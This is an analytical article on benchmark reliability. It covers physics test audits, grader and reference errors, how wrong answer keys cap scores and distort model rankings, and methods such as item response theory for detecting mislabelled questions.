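OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3 per cent on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 32.3 per cent on CritPt, a test of research-level problems. Physicists who used such models at work described them as far more capable than that. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, published in September 2026, a team led from Yale University and the trading firm Jump Trading had physicists review six tests and sort the apparent mistakes by whether the model, the grader or the test itself was at fault.

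### What the reviewers checked

Three of the tests draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics has advanced problems, some in several parts. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), which has 50 questions about the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

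On four of the tests, all but CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the audit had three steps:

1. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 502 questions. It had up to five attempts at each question from PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and one attempt at the others.
2. Each test's own grader marked the answers. It accepted an answer to 252 of the questions and rejected every attempt at the other 250.
3. Physics PhD students reviewed those 250. They saw the question, the reference, one of the model's answers and a preliminary review written by AI. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and one student reviewed the other 54. A third review settled any disagreement.

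If the question or its reference was faulty, the case counted as a benchmark error, whatever the grader had done.

For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a specialist reviewed every question in the audit, including those the model had answered correctly. Reviewers were told to sketch an approach before reading any reference solution, then to fix a flawed question if possible and supply a checked answer.

| Test | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
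|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | not known | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | not known | 21 |
| All | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

By this count, 63 per cent of the cases were benchmark errors, 31 per cent were grader errors and 6 per cent were model errors. But the total combines two kinds of cases. On the first four tests, every case is a question that the model had apparently failed. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the benchmark errors are all the flawed questions that reviewers found, including some that the model had passed. The model originally scored 61 per cent on CMT-Benchmark, or about 30 of the 50 questions. Only 20 questions had no flaw, so it must have matched the reference on at least ten flawed ones. The 250 questions on which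 the model's answer was rejected are a cleaner sample, with 57 per cent benchmark errors, 38 per cent grader errors and 5 per cent model errors.

### Equal formulas marked wrong

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, and a rope runs around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top of them. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

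The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. The line from the top centre to a lower one therefore makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3) and whose sine is 1/√3. The rest takes three steps:

1. The lower balls hold up the top one with three equal contact forces N, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6.
2. The sideways part of N pushes each lower ball outwards with a force of N/√3 = P/(3√2).
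3. The rope pulls each lower ball in two directions 60 degrees apart, which gives an inward pull of √3T. Setting this equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6).

On one PHYBench problem, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18. PHYBench's grader, a program that scores how far one expression is from another, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

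The PRISM-Physics grader also rejected a four-part answer about a diver, though the reviewer noted that "the two responses are identical." The answer differed from the reference only in details such as writing bx/m for (b/m)x.

Such errors can distort comparisons between models, because some models happen to write formulas in the form the program accepts. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5 per cent and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5. After the corrections, they scored 89.9 and 90.2, so most of the original 20-point gap probably came from notation.

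Language-model judges make this kind of mistake too, but less often. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a stretched polymer. The judge wrongly rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's formula, which had a minus sign to show attraction and an extra factor that tends to 1 for small extensions, the case the question is about. The reviewers found only three other grader errors among the exam's 98 rejected questions.

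### A missing convention that changes the energy fourfold

CritPt's challenge 44 is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which magnetic spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and each interacts with its three neighbours. Part of the task is to calculate the lowest energy of a small lattice to three decimal places, with all three interaction strengths J equal to 1.

The original question doesn't write out the formula for the energy, and physicists use two versions of it. One multiplies the Pauli matrices σ of neighbouring spins. The other multiplies their spin operators S, which are half as large. Since

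S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4

every energy in the second version is a quarter of the energy in the first. If the lowest energy were −8 with Pauli matrices, it would be −2 with spin operators.

A judge that compares −2 with a reference of −8 will correctly report that they don't match. A better judge could detect that the ratio is exactly four and propose a possible reason, but it couldn't determine which version the question's author meant. The expert fixed the question by writing out the formula with Pauli matrices, so that it has only one right answer.

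Sometimes the question is fine and only the reference needs correcting. In one item from Humanity's Last Exam, the task is to find the ratio (1 − cos θ<sub>14</sub>)/(1 − cos θ<sub>34</sub>) for the angles between certain stars. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. The reference answer is −√2 because of an arithmetic slip in the last line. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and checking the sign would have exposed the mistake.

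Other questions can't be answered. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. The model replied that the question didn't contain enough information, but the reference answer is 33 nanoseconds.

A question and its reference can also both be flawed. A CMT-Benchmark item lists four statements about the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, and asks which are true. The reference was a and c, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered a and b. The reviewer found that the question left out the number of dimensions and two other assumptions, and that the reference had wrongly omitted b. With those assumptions stated, the correct answer is a, b and c, and the model gave that answer to the revised question.

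### How much a better judge would fix

The counts from the four tests with rejected questions separate the effect of correcting grader errors from the effect of removing flawed questions. The table's first column gives the share of questions GPT-5.6-Sol solved in the audit run under the original grading. The second adds the answers that the grader wrongly marked as incorrect, as a perfect judge with the same references would. The last also leaves out the flawed questions.

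| Test | Original grading (%) | Grader errors fixed (%) | Flawed questions also removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| PHYBench | 44 | 84 | 97 |
| UGPhysics | 78 | 81 | 99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 51 | 53 | 93 |

(A question counts as solved if any attempt at it was right, and the calculation takes every accepted answer to be correct.)

PRISM-Physics and PHYBench, which used rule-based programs for grading, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. A language-model judge would have marked most of those answers correct without any changes to the references. The other two tests already used a language model for grading, at least as a backup to a program, and even a perfect judge would have added only two or three points to their scores. Almost all of the remaining gap on Humanity's Last Exam comes from faulty questions and references. A judge that matches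 answers more accurately won't fix these, and it will reject the right answer to the star question more reliably because the reference is wrong.

### Scores before and after

For the published scores, GPT-5.6-Sol answered each question again four times, and the researchers averaged the results. A language-model judge using the prompt from Humanity's Last Exam graded the answers for all the corrected scores. The last two columns convert the percentages into the average number of accepted answers per attempt at the whole test, rounded.

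| Test | Questions, before → after | Score, before → after (%) | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 96 | 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 31 | 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 23 | 47 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 27 | 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 13 | 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 83 | 76 |

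(The original CritPt score is an average of five attempts, from a different organisation.)

On Humanity's Last Exam, the number of accepted answers fell slightly, but the score rose by 31 points because the researchers removed 86 questions, nearly all of which the model had failed. The same happened on UGPhysics. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers increased several-fold, so those gains don't depend on the removal of questions.

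CMT-Benchmark is the most convincing of the six. The researchers repaired 29 of the 30 flawed questions and dropped the other, and the same judge graded the answers before and after. About 12 more answers counted as correct after the changes, while the number of questions stayed almost the same.

Dropping questions that a model fails will raise its score even if the questions are good. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* acknowledges that the two sets differ, but says that for many of the dropped questions the model's answer was correct and the reference was wrong. The results on CMT-Benchmark support this. The argument holds only if the reviewers correctly identified the flawed questions.

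### Doubts about the labels

Reviewers gave conflicting labels to 56 (29 per cent) of the 196 questions that had two reviews. In 34 of those, one reviewer blamed the test and the other blamed the grader, which matters little for judging the model. In the other 22, only one reviewer blamed the model. Thirteen of these 22 were from Humanity's Last Exam, more than the eight errors attributed to the model in the final count.

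The students also read the model's answer and the AI-written review before deciding, which may have biased them toward the model. Most of the physicians who rechecked MedCalc-Bench saw neither the old reference nor the new one.

The error rate for Humanity's Last Exam is also high compared with other audits. The re-grading found benchmark errors in 86 of the 202 physics questions (43 per cent), not counting any flaws in the questions it accepted. Yeadon and colleagues examined 90 of the exam's physics questions and corrected or discarded 28 per cent. If 28 per cent is right for the whole set, about 29 of the dropped questions were sound and the model got them wrong. Counting them as failures would lower its corrected score from 78.7 to about 63 per cent (91 of 145), which is still well above 47.3 but far from saturation.

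The audit of the four tests also couldn't find false acceptances, because nobody reviewed the 252 accepted questions. On CMT-Benchmark, where specialists read everything, the model had matched the references of at least ten flawed questions. Some of those matches will be harmless, because a model can guess the convention the author intended, but others may not be.

Auditing only the questions that the model failed probably inflates the corrected scores only a little. Suppose a test has 80 sound questions, of which the model answers 60 correctly, and 20 flawed ones, of which it matches the reference on 5. Its true score on the sound questions is 75 per cent. The audit removes the 15 flawed questions that the model failed and keeps the 5 that it passed, so the corrected score is 65 out of 85, or 76 per cent. The bigger problem is that those 5 flawed questions stay in the test, with their wrong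 references, for the next user.

The choice of questions also depended on a single model, because the researchers dropped only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. This slightly favoured GPT-5.6-Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had about four fewer accepted answers after the cuts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had about seven fewer.

### CritPt without its official answers

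Of the three expert-written tests, CritPt shows the largest gap between original and corrected scores, and the reasons for that gap are the hardest to establish. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that models fall far short of what physics research demands. According to Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge. The answers are numbers, formulas or short Python functions, and an automatic grader marks them on a server run by the benchmark's makers.

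The official references aren't public. That keeps them out of training data, but it also meant that the Yale team couldn't check them. Its physicists solved the challenges themselves and used their own solutions as references. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges, because the team had no specialists available for the rest, and found flaws in 21. They repaired 19 of these and dropped two. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose in two stages:

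| Challenges | References and grading | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 70, original wording | Official references and grader | 32.3 |
| 56, original wording | Auditors' references, language-model judge | 82.6 |
| 54, including 19 repaired | Auditors' references, language-model judge | 87.5 |

Repairing the questions added only about 5 points, and the other 50 appeared before anyone edited them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* correctly concludes that most of the gap reflects differences in evaluation, but several things changed at once.

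One possible explanation is the choice of challenges. The model originally scored 32.3 per cent, or about 23 right answers out of 70. Even if all 23 were among the 56 challenges the physicists covered, it would have scored about 40 per cent on those, so the selection can explain at most 8 points.

Tool use may also have affected the scores. The original scores come from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which describes runs without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools. In the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol could use tools through OpenAI's Codex, which should help with long calculations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit either, and its score still rose from 17.7 to 54.6 per cent. Even if all its original right answers were among the 54 retained challenges, its original score on those challenges would have been 23 per cent, so at least 30 points of its gain must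 have come from something other than tools or the choice of challenges.

Apart from the repairs and ordinary variation between runs, the remaining possible explanations are the references and the grading. The official references may contain errors, or the official grader may reject correct answers in an unexpected form, as PHYBench's did. The auditors' references may also be wrong in places, since only one physicist worked on each challenge and the rules allowed help from AI tools. A physicist who relied on a model for a difficult step could have made the same mistake as GPT-5.6-Sol, and the judge would then have marked the model's answer correct. The audit shows that the model usually reaches the same answer as a specialist, but nobody on the team could compare the two sets of references, so it can't show how many official ones are wrong.

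Other evidence suggests that the original scores were too low. The makers have since released CritPt v2, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as a revision by the makers and other physicists to correct errors, typos and underspecified questions. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on v2 after the makers had made the grader more robust. Seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each would score at least 43 per cent. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists for the original version is 35.7 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2. These results rely on the makers' own references, and an unknown part of the improvement comes from models being able to run code in the new version.

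Anthropic commissioned its own corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 per cent on the corrected version. The Yale team points out that it used a different model, questions and judge, so the close match with its 87.5 per cent may be partly luck.

The original version had also stopped showing progress. Sous (2026), one of the audit's leaders, notes in the essay *Is Physics Dead?* that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better on it than GPT-5.6-Sol. But outsiders will find it hard to check whether the new references are better, because the evaluation set for CritPt v2 is also private and, according to Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)*, only approved laboratories and researchers can use the grader.

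### What GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong

After the corrections, the model answered correctly at most once in four attempts on 45 questions across the six tests. Of these, 19 came from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers found that the errors often came from misapplied physics rather than missing knowledge.

Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. One item asks for the sum of three diagrams' symmetry factors, which correct for counting the same process more than once. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then reported the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. This may not be purely the model's error, since some physicists use "symmetry factor" for the reciprocal. In a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp, the model used the one wavelength that the question had ruled out.

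The model also overlooked special cases. A CMT-Benchmark question allows the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero. The model accepted the claim that the material is always a superconductor, but it isn't one when the rate is zero, because electrons that can't hop can't carry a current. In another question, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model used the motion of the centre of mass to work out where the pieces land. The centre of mass depends on where all the pieces are at the same moment, but they can land at different times.

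The corrected scores apply only to questions with a definite answer. When the researchers tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

### Fifty new problems and several wrong solutions

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues tried to avoid both kinds of fault by collecting 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the field about a day or less to solve.

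The researchers removed the need for a judge by making every answer numerical. One contributor had asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The researchers added values for the particle's mass and speed and the material's properties, and asked for the rate in two cases. The same method would have prevented the error in the rope question. If P is 30 newtons, both P/(3√6) and √6P/18 come to 4.08 newtons, and a simple program can compare them.

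GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web access, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The lowest-scoring of the five agents, built on the open model GLM 5.3, got 21.

At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and each time the expert's own solution turned out to contain a subtle error. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. Each error, if left uncorrected, would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points. These cases are stronger evidence than an outside reviewer's label, because the people who admitted the mistakes had written the solutions and had reason to defend them.

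The check had the same limitation as the Yale audit, though. It began with answers that Astra had apparently got wrong, so it would have missed any expert's error that Astra repeated. Such shared errors could have occurred because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Each agent attempted the set only once per condition, and a second run might differ by a problem or two. Without web access, Astra scored 46.

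Astra failed only one problem, which every other agent also failed. The task is to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depends partly on a loose reading of the question's terms.

A question with a numerical answer can still be ambiguous if it doesn't state its conventions, as the Kitaev question shows. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems in the set that hadn't fully specified their conventions. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept each convention the agents had used, but an agent that chose another valid convention would still be marked wrong. They warn anyone who repeats the test that the set may contain other ambiguities.

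## How unsound references cap a score, and how to find them

The two points that each uncorrected error would have cost Astra on TheoPhysEval follow from a formula that works for a test of any size. Let w be the share of questions with unsound references, p the share of the sound questions that a model answers correctly, and m the share of the unsound questions on which the judge accepts the model's answer. If the judge matches answers perfectly and always follows the reference, the measured score is

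S = (1 − w)p + wm

Suppose that 10 per cent of the references are wrong. A model that is right about everything has p = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 90 per cent, and no later model can score higher by being more accurate. Physicists who re-graded the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam found 43 per cent of them faulty. If they are right, the limit there is 57 per cent.

A model can exceed the limit only by matching some of the unsound references. To score 93 per cent on the first test, it must match at least 30 per cent of them, since 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.93. That may be harmless if the references are too narrow, because a model that answers "Peking" is right and also matches the reference. If the references are wrong, the model is repeating their mistakes, possibly because it saw the answer key in training.

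### What is left among the failures

The limit begins to matter well before a model reaches it. Suppose again that w = 0.10 and m = 0, and that the model is right equally often on sound and unsound questions. In a test of 1,000 questions, the judge rejects all 100 answers to the unsound ones. A model with p = 0.50 also fails 450 of the 900 sound questions. It was right on 50 of the unsound ones, so correct answers make up 50 of its 550 marked failures, or 9 per cent. A model with p = 0.95 fails only 45 sound questions and is right on 95 of the unsound ones, so correct answers make up 95 of its 145 marked failures, or 66 per cent.

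| True accuracy (%) | Measured score (%) | Marked wrong (%) | Correct answers among those marked wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 9 |
| 80 | 72.0 | 28.0 | 29 |
| 90 | 81.0 | 19.0 | 47 |
| 95 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 66 |
| 99 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 91 |

So a test can become less informative as a model improves, even if nobody changes the test. Between the last two rows, the model's real error rate falls by four fifths, from 5 per cent of questions to 1 per cent, but the number of answers marked wrong falls by only a quarter. A developer who reads those answers to find out what the model can't do will mostly be reading correct ones.

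Real tests are messier because m is rarely zero. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that an older image classifier had failed to recognise. The labels on the pictures serve as reference answers, and people had independently relabelled about half of the set. Of the best model's errors, 51 per cent fell on pictures for which the test accepted no correct label. When Guo accepted only objects that the relabellers had found in the picture, the model's score rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, although about one in six of the original grades had been wrong. For every 100 pictures, about 9 grades changed from wrong to right and about 8 from right to wrong, because the old labels had also given the model credit for naming things that weren't there.

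### Do reference errors leave the ranking alone?

Many people use a benchmark only to find out which model is better, and a limit on scores that applied equally to every model would do little harm to that comparison. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in its references "affect all models equally" and therefore don't distort the ranking. The benchmark has 57,750 engineering questions in nine fields. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote both the questions and the references, and expert validation is still to come.

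That would be true if every model had the same m. The term wm would then add the same amount to every score, and the model with the higher p would always come out ahead. But models can differ in m. Here are two models on a test of 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong references:

| | Sound questions right (of 900) | Wrong references matched (of 100) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (p = 0.90, m = 0.5) | 810 | 50 | 86.0 |
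| Model B (p = 0.94, m = 0) | 846 | 0 | 84.6 |

Model B gets the lower score even though it is more accurate and never repeats the references' mistakes. In general, the weaker model scores higher if w times its lead in m is greater than (1 − w) times its deficit in p. With w = 0.10, a nine-point lead in m offsets a one-point deficit in p.

A large difference in m is plausible when one of the models is related to the model that wrote the references. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer, share an architecture or are of similar size. On ERI, the top model was OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI also made GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the test, and one of the three judges, though Naser and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that the models that wrote, took and judged it share no training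 pipeline.

They also checked the scores for signs of wrong references. The three judges saw the reference and rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. If a reference is wrong, a strong model should give the right answer and lose marks for disagreeing with the reference. The strongest models scored 3 or less on only 1.7 per cent of the questions. Small models might also repeat a reference's mistake while strong ones avoid it, so the researchers counted the questions on which small models outscored the strongest ones. These inversions occurred on less than 0.1 per cent of the questions.

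Naser and colleagues go too far in calling this an upper bound on systematic errors in the references. If GPT-5 Mini and the strongest models all make the same mistake, those models score high and both checks miss it. The search for inversions also compares small models with large ones, but the rankings most at risk are those between models of similar strength.

GPT-5 averaged 4.48 and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 4.31. If only 1.7 per cent of the references are wrong, they can't explain the gap of 0.17, because even the largest possible advantage, four points on each of those questions, would add only 0.07 to GPT-5's average. If 10 per cent are wrong, an average advantage of 1.7 points on those questions would explain the whole gap. So GPT-5's first place is safe if the 1.7 per cent figure is about right, and the expert validation would settle whether it is.

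When researchers have corrected a test and compared the rankings, the changes have usually been small. In Guo's study, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten language models on 12 multiple-choice tests, then removed the questions that its software flagged for writing errors, such as unclear wording. Some models again moved by up to two places, more than they did when the researchers removed questions at random. The ERI argument is therefore a fair approximation for models that are far apart, but it is least reliable for close competitors, which are the models people most need a ranking for.

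### A curve that falls as models get better

Finding the unsound references by hand means reading the whole test. Land and Bikel, two researchers at the AI company Writer, developed a way to decide what to read first. Stronger models match the reference more often than weaker ones on a sound question, but tend to match it less often when the reference is wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, measure this with a curve from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of the people who take a test and the properties of its questions at the same time. Here language models are the test-takers, and the probability that a model of ability θ matches the reference is

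P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

The curve has four parameters for each question:

- c is the lower limit, the probability for a very weak model. On a question with four options it is often near 0.25.
- d is the upper limit, the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.
- b is the difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between c and d.
- a is the steepness of the curve at that point.

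A hard but sound question has a high b and a d close to 1, because a good enough model will get it right. If the reference is wrong, d should be close to 0.

Fitting the curve and looking for low values of d has two problems. Nearly two thirds of the questions had a d above 0.999 and some of the rest had one at almost exactly 0, so d gave little basis for ranking them. The fitting program could also settle on a poor solution. For one question with a wrong reference, it gave d = 0.73, although the stronger models plainly rejected the reference.

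Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare how well the two curves explain what the models did. The measure of fit, ℓ, is the average logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to each model's actual result. The indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

and a positive value makes the reference suspect.

Suppose ten models answer a question. Three of the five weaker models match the reference, and none of the five stronger ones do. With d = 1 the curve can't fall as ability rises, so its best fit is flat at about 0.3, the overall share of matches. That gives ℓ = 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.61. With d = 0 the curve can drop from 0.6 for the weaker models to almost 0 for the stronger ones, giving ℓ = (3 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4) / 10 = −0.34. The difference is 0.27, so the question goes near the top of the review list.

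### How well the detector works

The data were answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to questions from seven benchmarks, 20,986 questions in all. Four of the benchmarks test judges by having them pick the best of several responses, and the other three are multiple-choice tests in science and maths. Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability using only questions on which the generally better models did better, so that bad references wouldn't distort the scale. They then kept those estimates fixed and fitted each question separately.

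The detector flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 with the highest indicator values, 95 per cent had a wrong reference, excluding questions where the choice was a matter of taste. Among all 874, 81 per cent were either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of the questions that weren't flagged. In one of the worst errors, the response marked as better, on business etiquette in Japan, states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some of the errors came from earlier tests, from which the benchmarks' makers had copied them along with the questions.

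The much simpler method of ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the reference did almost as well, with 91.5 per cent precision in the top 200. Counting the rejections of all 114 models equally gave only 73.5 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which models to trust. The detector also needs a large panel. Its precision in the top 100 was 98 per cent with all the models, 90 per cent with 29 and 71 per cent with seven, at which point the simple count was slightly better.

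The 95 per cent needs a caveat, because a model, not a human, decided which references were wrong. GPT-5.4 made each decision after reading the arguments of up to three strong models on each side. If strong models share a mistaken belief, they will reject a correct reference, the detector will flag it, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of the questions, but that doesn't address mistaken beliefs it shares with the other models. Land and Bikel acknowledge this limitation and recommend reviewing the flagged questions rather than treating the flags as corrections.

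Truong and colleagues looked for suspicious questions using a correlation that measures whether models that pass one question also tend to pass the others. For each of nine benchmarks, an expert then read the 50 most suspicious-looking questions. Two of the nine were school maths tests that another team had already revised systematically, and the experts still found 16 more invalid questions in them.

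A list of probable errors also makes it possible to estimate m, and Land and Bikel found an unusually high value for Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B. This is a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. On the tests of judging, it agreed with 78 per cent of the references that the detector flagged as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. About a tenth of the questions in one of those tests, RewardBench 2, have a positive Δℓ. If the same difference held for all of them, it would add about 4 points to Skywork's score on that test, where it ranks high on the leaderboard. Skywork may have trained on data that overlaps with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it towards them, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

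### Word meanings: models flag, lexicographers decide

A study of word meanings from 2026 left the final decision to experts and then measured the effect on scores. In word sense disambiguation, a system reads a word in a sentence and picks the right meaning from a list of dictionary senses. The standard English test is more than ten years old in parts, and researchers had already corrected it once, in 2022. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected it again in three steps:

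1. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered all 4,917 questions. If at least six of them disputed the label, the question went to review. This produced 363 questions.
2. Three professional lexicographers each chose a sense for every flagged question. They didn't know the existing label, the models' choices or one another's answers.
3. If at least two of them agreed on a sense, it became the label. Otherwise the researchers removed the question.

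The lexicographers changed 211 labels and kept 96, and the researchers removed 56 questions. In a sentence about American companies buying stakes in auctioned "fields", the lexicographers changed the label from enclosed farmland to a region with something valuable underground, such as oil. The 96 unchanged labels are a good argument for the third step. If the researchers had adopted GPT-5.5's preferences without it, they would have put errors into about a quarter of the questions they meant to repair.

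The researchers then graded the same answers against three generations of labels:

| System (accuracy, %) | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

SANDWiCH, a smaller system trained specifically for this task, came first on the original labels but is about ten points behind on the newest ones, so it is a real example of Model A. Its m was presumably high because it had learned from human-labelled text with the same kinds of mistakes as the test. Philippov and colleagues have some evidence that such mistakes are common. They had GPT-5.5 relabel the training text of three older systems, then retrained the systems without changing anything else. All three improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points even on the original test labels.

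The newest labels, in the last column, may favour language models, since a label could change only if GPT-5.5 had disputed it. But the order had already reversed with the 2022 labels, which people corrected before any of these language models existed.

### Had the models memorised the answers?

The old labels had been public for years, so a language model might have memorised them. A model repeating them from memory would lose a point wherever the lexicographers replaced a label. But GPT-5.5 gained a point on 190 of the 211 changed questions, lost one on 5, and was wrong under both labels on the other 16. It couldn't have memorised the new labels, which didn't exist when the developers trained it.

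This is good evidence against recitation, but the ratio of 190 to 5 makes it look stronger than it is. The 211 questions were in the review because most variants of GPT-5.5 had disagreed with the old labels, so GPT-5.5 had few points to lose. The selection didn't guarantee that the lexicographers would so often choose the same sense as GPT-5.5, since they could have kept the old label or picked a third one. Claude Fable 5, which gained 177 and lost 17, is a better test because Anthropic released it after the flagging and it wasn't used to choose the questions.

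The lexicographers' software may also have biased them slightly toward the models' answers. It highlighted the senses that an earlier annotator or one of the automatic systems had considered plausible, without showing which source had proposed which. The instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint, but the researchers haven't tested whether the highlights affected the lexicographers' choices.

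The argument also applies only to the labels that turned out to be wrong. On the thousands of questions with correct labels, a model that has memorised the answer and a model that understands the sentence give the same response.

### When disagreement points the wrong way

Every method in this section starts from a disagreement between models and references, but sometimes the models are wrong. Very hard questions can therefore cause false alarms. Land and Bikel included 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test whose writers deliberately made the wrong options tempting, and treated all its references as correct. The detector flagged six of these references. On these questions, weak models guess more or less at random and stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong option, so the share of answers that match the reference falls as ability rises, just as it does when the reference is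 wrong. The two cases can't be told apart from the models' responses. Nobody checked whether the six references are correct, so some of the alarms may not be false.

Failure by every model is a stronger sign of an unsound reference, but not proof. Guo looked at the 1,892 pictures in ImageNet, the much larger collection behind ImageNet-Hard, that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. People had relabelled nearly all of them, and 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole collection. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several objects, so the classifiers may have named a different one. Only about a tenth were hard pictures, with a single correctly labelled object that no classifier could recognise.

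The item response curve doesn't help with such questions, because it needs a difference between weak and strong models. Land and Bikel had to set aside 27 questions on which every generative model disagreed with the reference and read them by hand. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models missed. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, a fault anyone can see. In another, the reference answer is to check the patient's pulse, but every model's answer was to assess the patient and call for help. A clinician would have to decide which answer is right, and none had reviewed the list, so the paper describes the questions only as needing review.

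Models also share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. Correcting this test's key by majority vote would therefore replace many sound references with wrong answers, as it would have in the cybersecurity tests. The problem may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Agreement among strong models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

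Mistakes that the models share with the reference are harder to notice, as in the revisions of Humanity's Last Exam. One of the word-sense questions uses the phrase "negotiation text". The old label defined "negotiation" as a discussion meant to produce an agreement, and GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all chose that sense in their main runs. All three lexicographers chose a different sense, the activity of negotiating. They saw the question only because other runs of GPT-5.5 had disputed the label.

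Nobody knows how many such errors remain among the 4,554 word-sense questions the lexicographers never saw. Five model families that had no part in the flagging unanimously reject only 16 of those labels, but this count, too, misses any mistake the models share. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that only a random sample checked by people would give the real figure. If lexicographers read a random 200 of the unflagged questions and found four wrong labels, about 90 of the 4,554 would probably be wrong.

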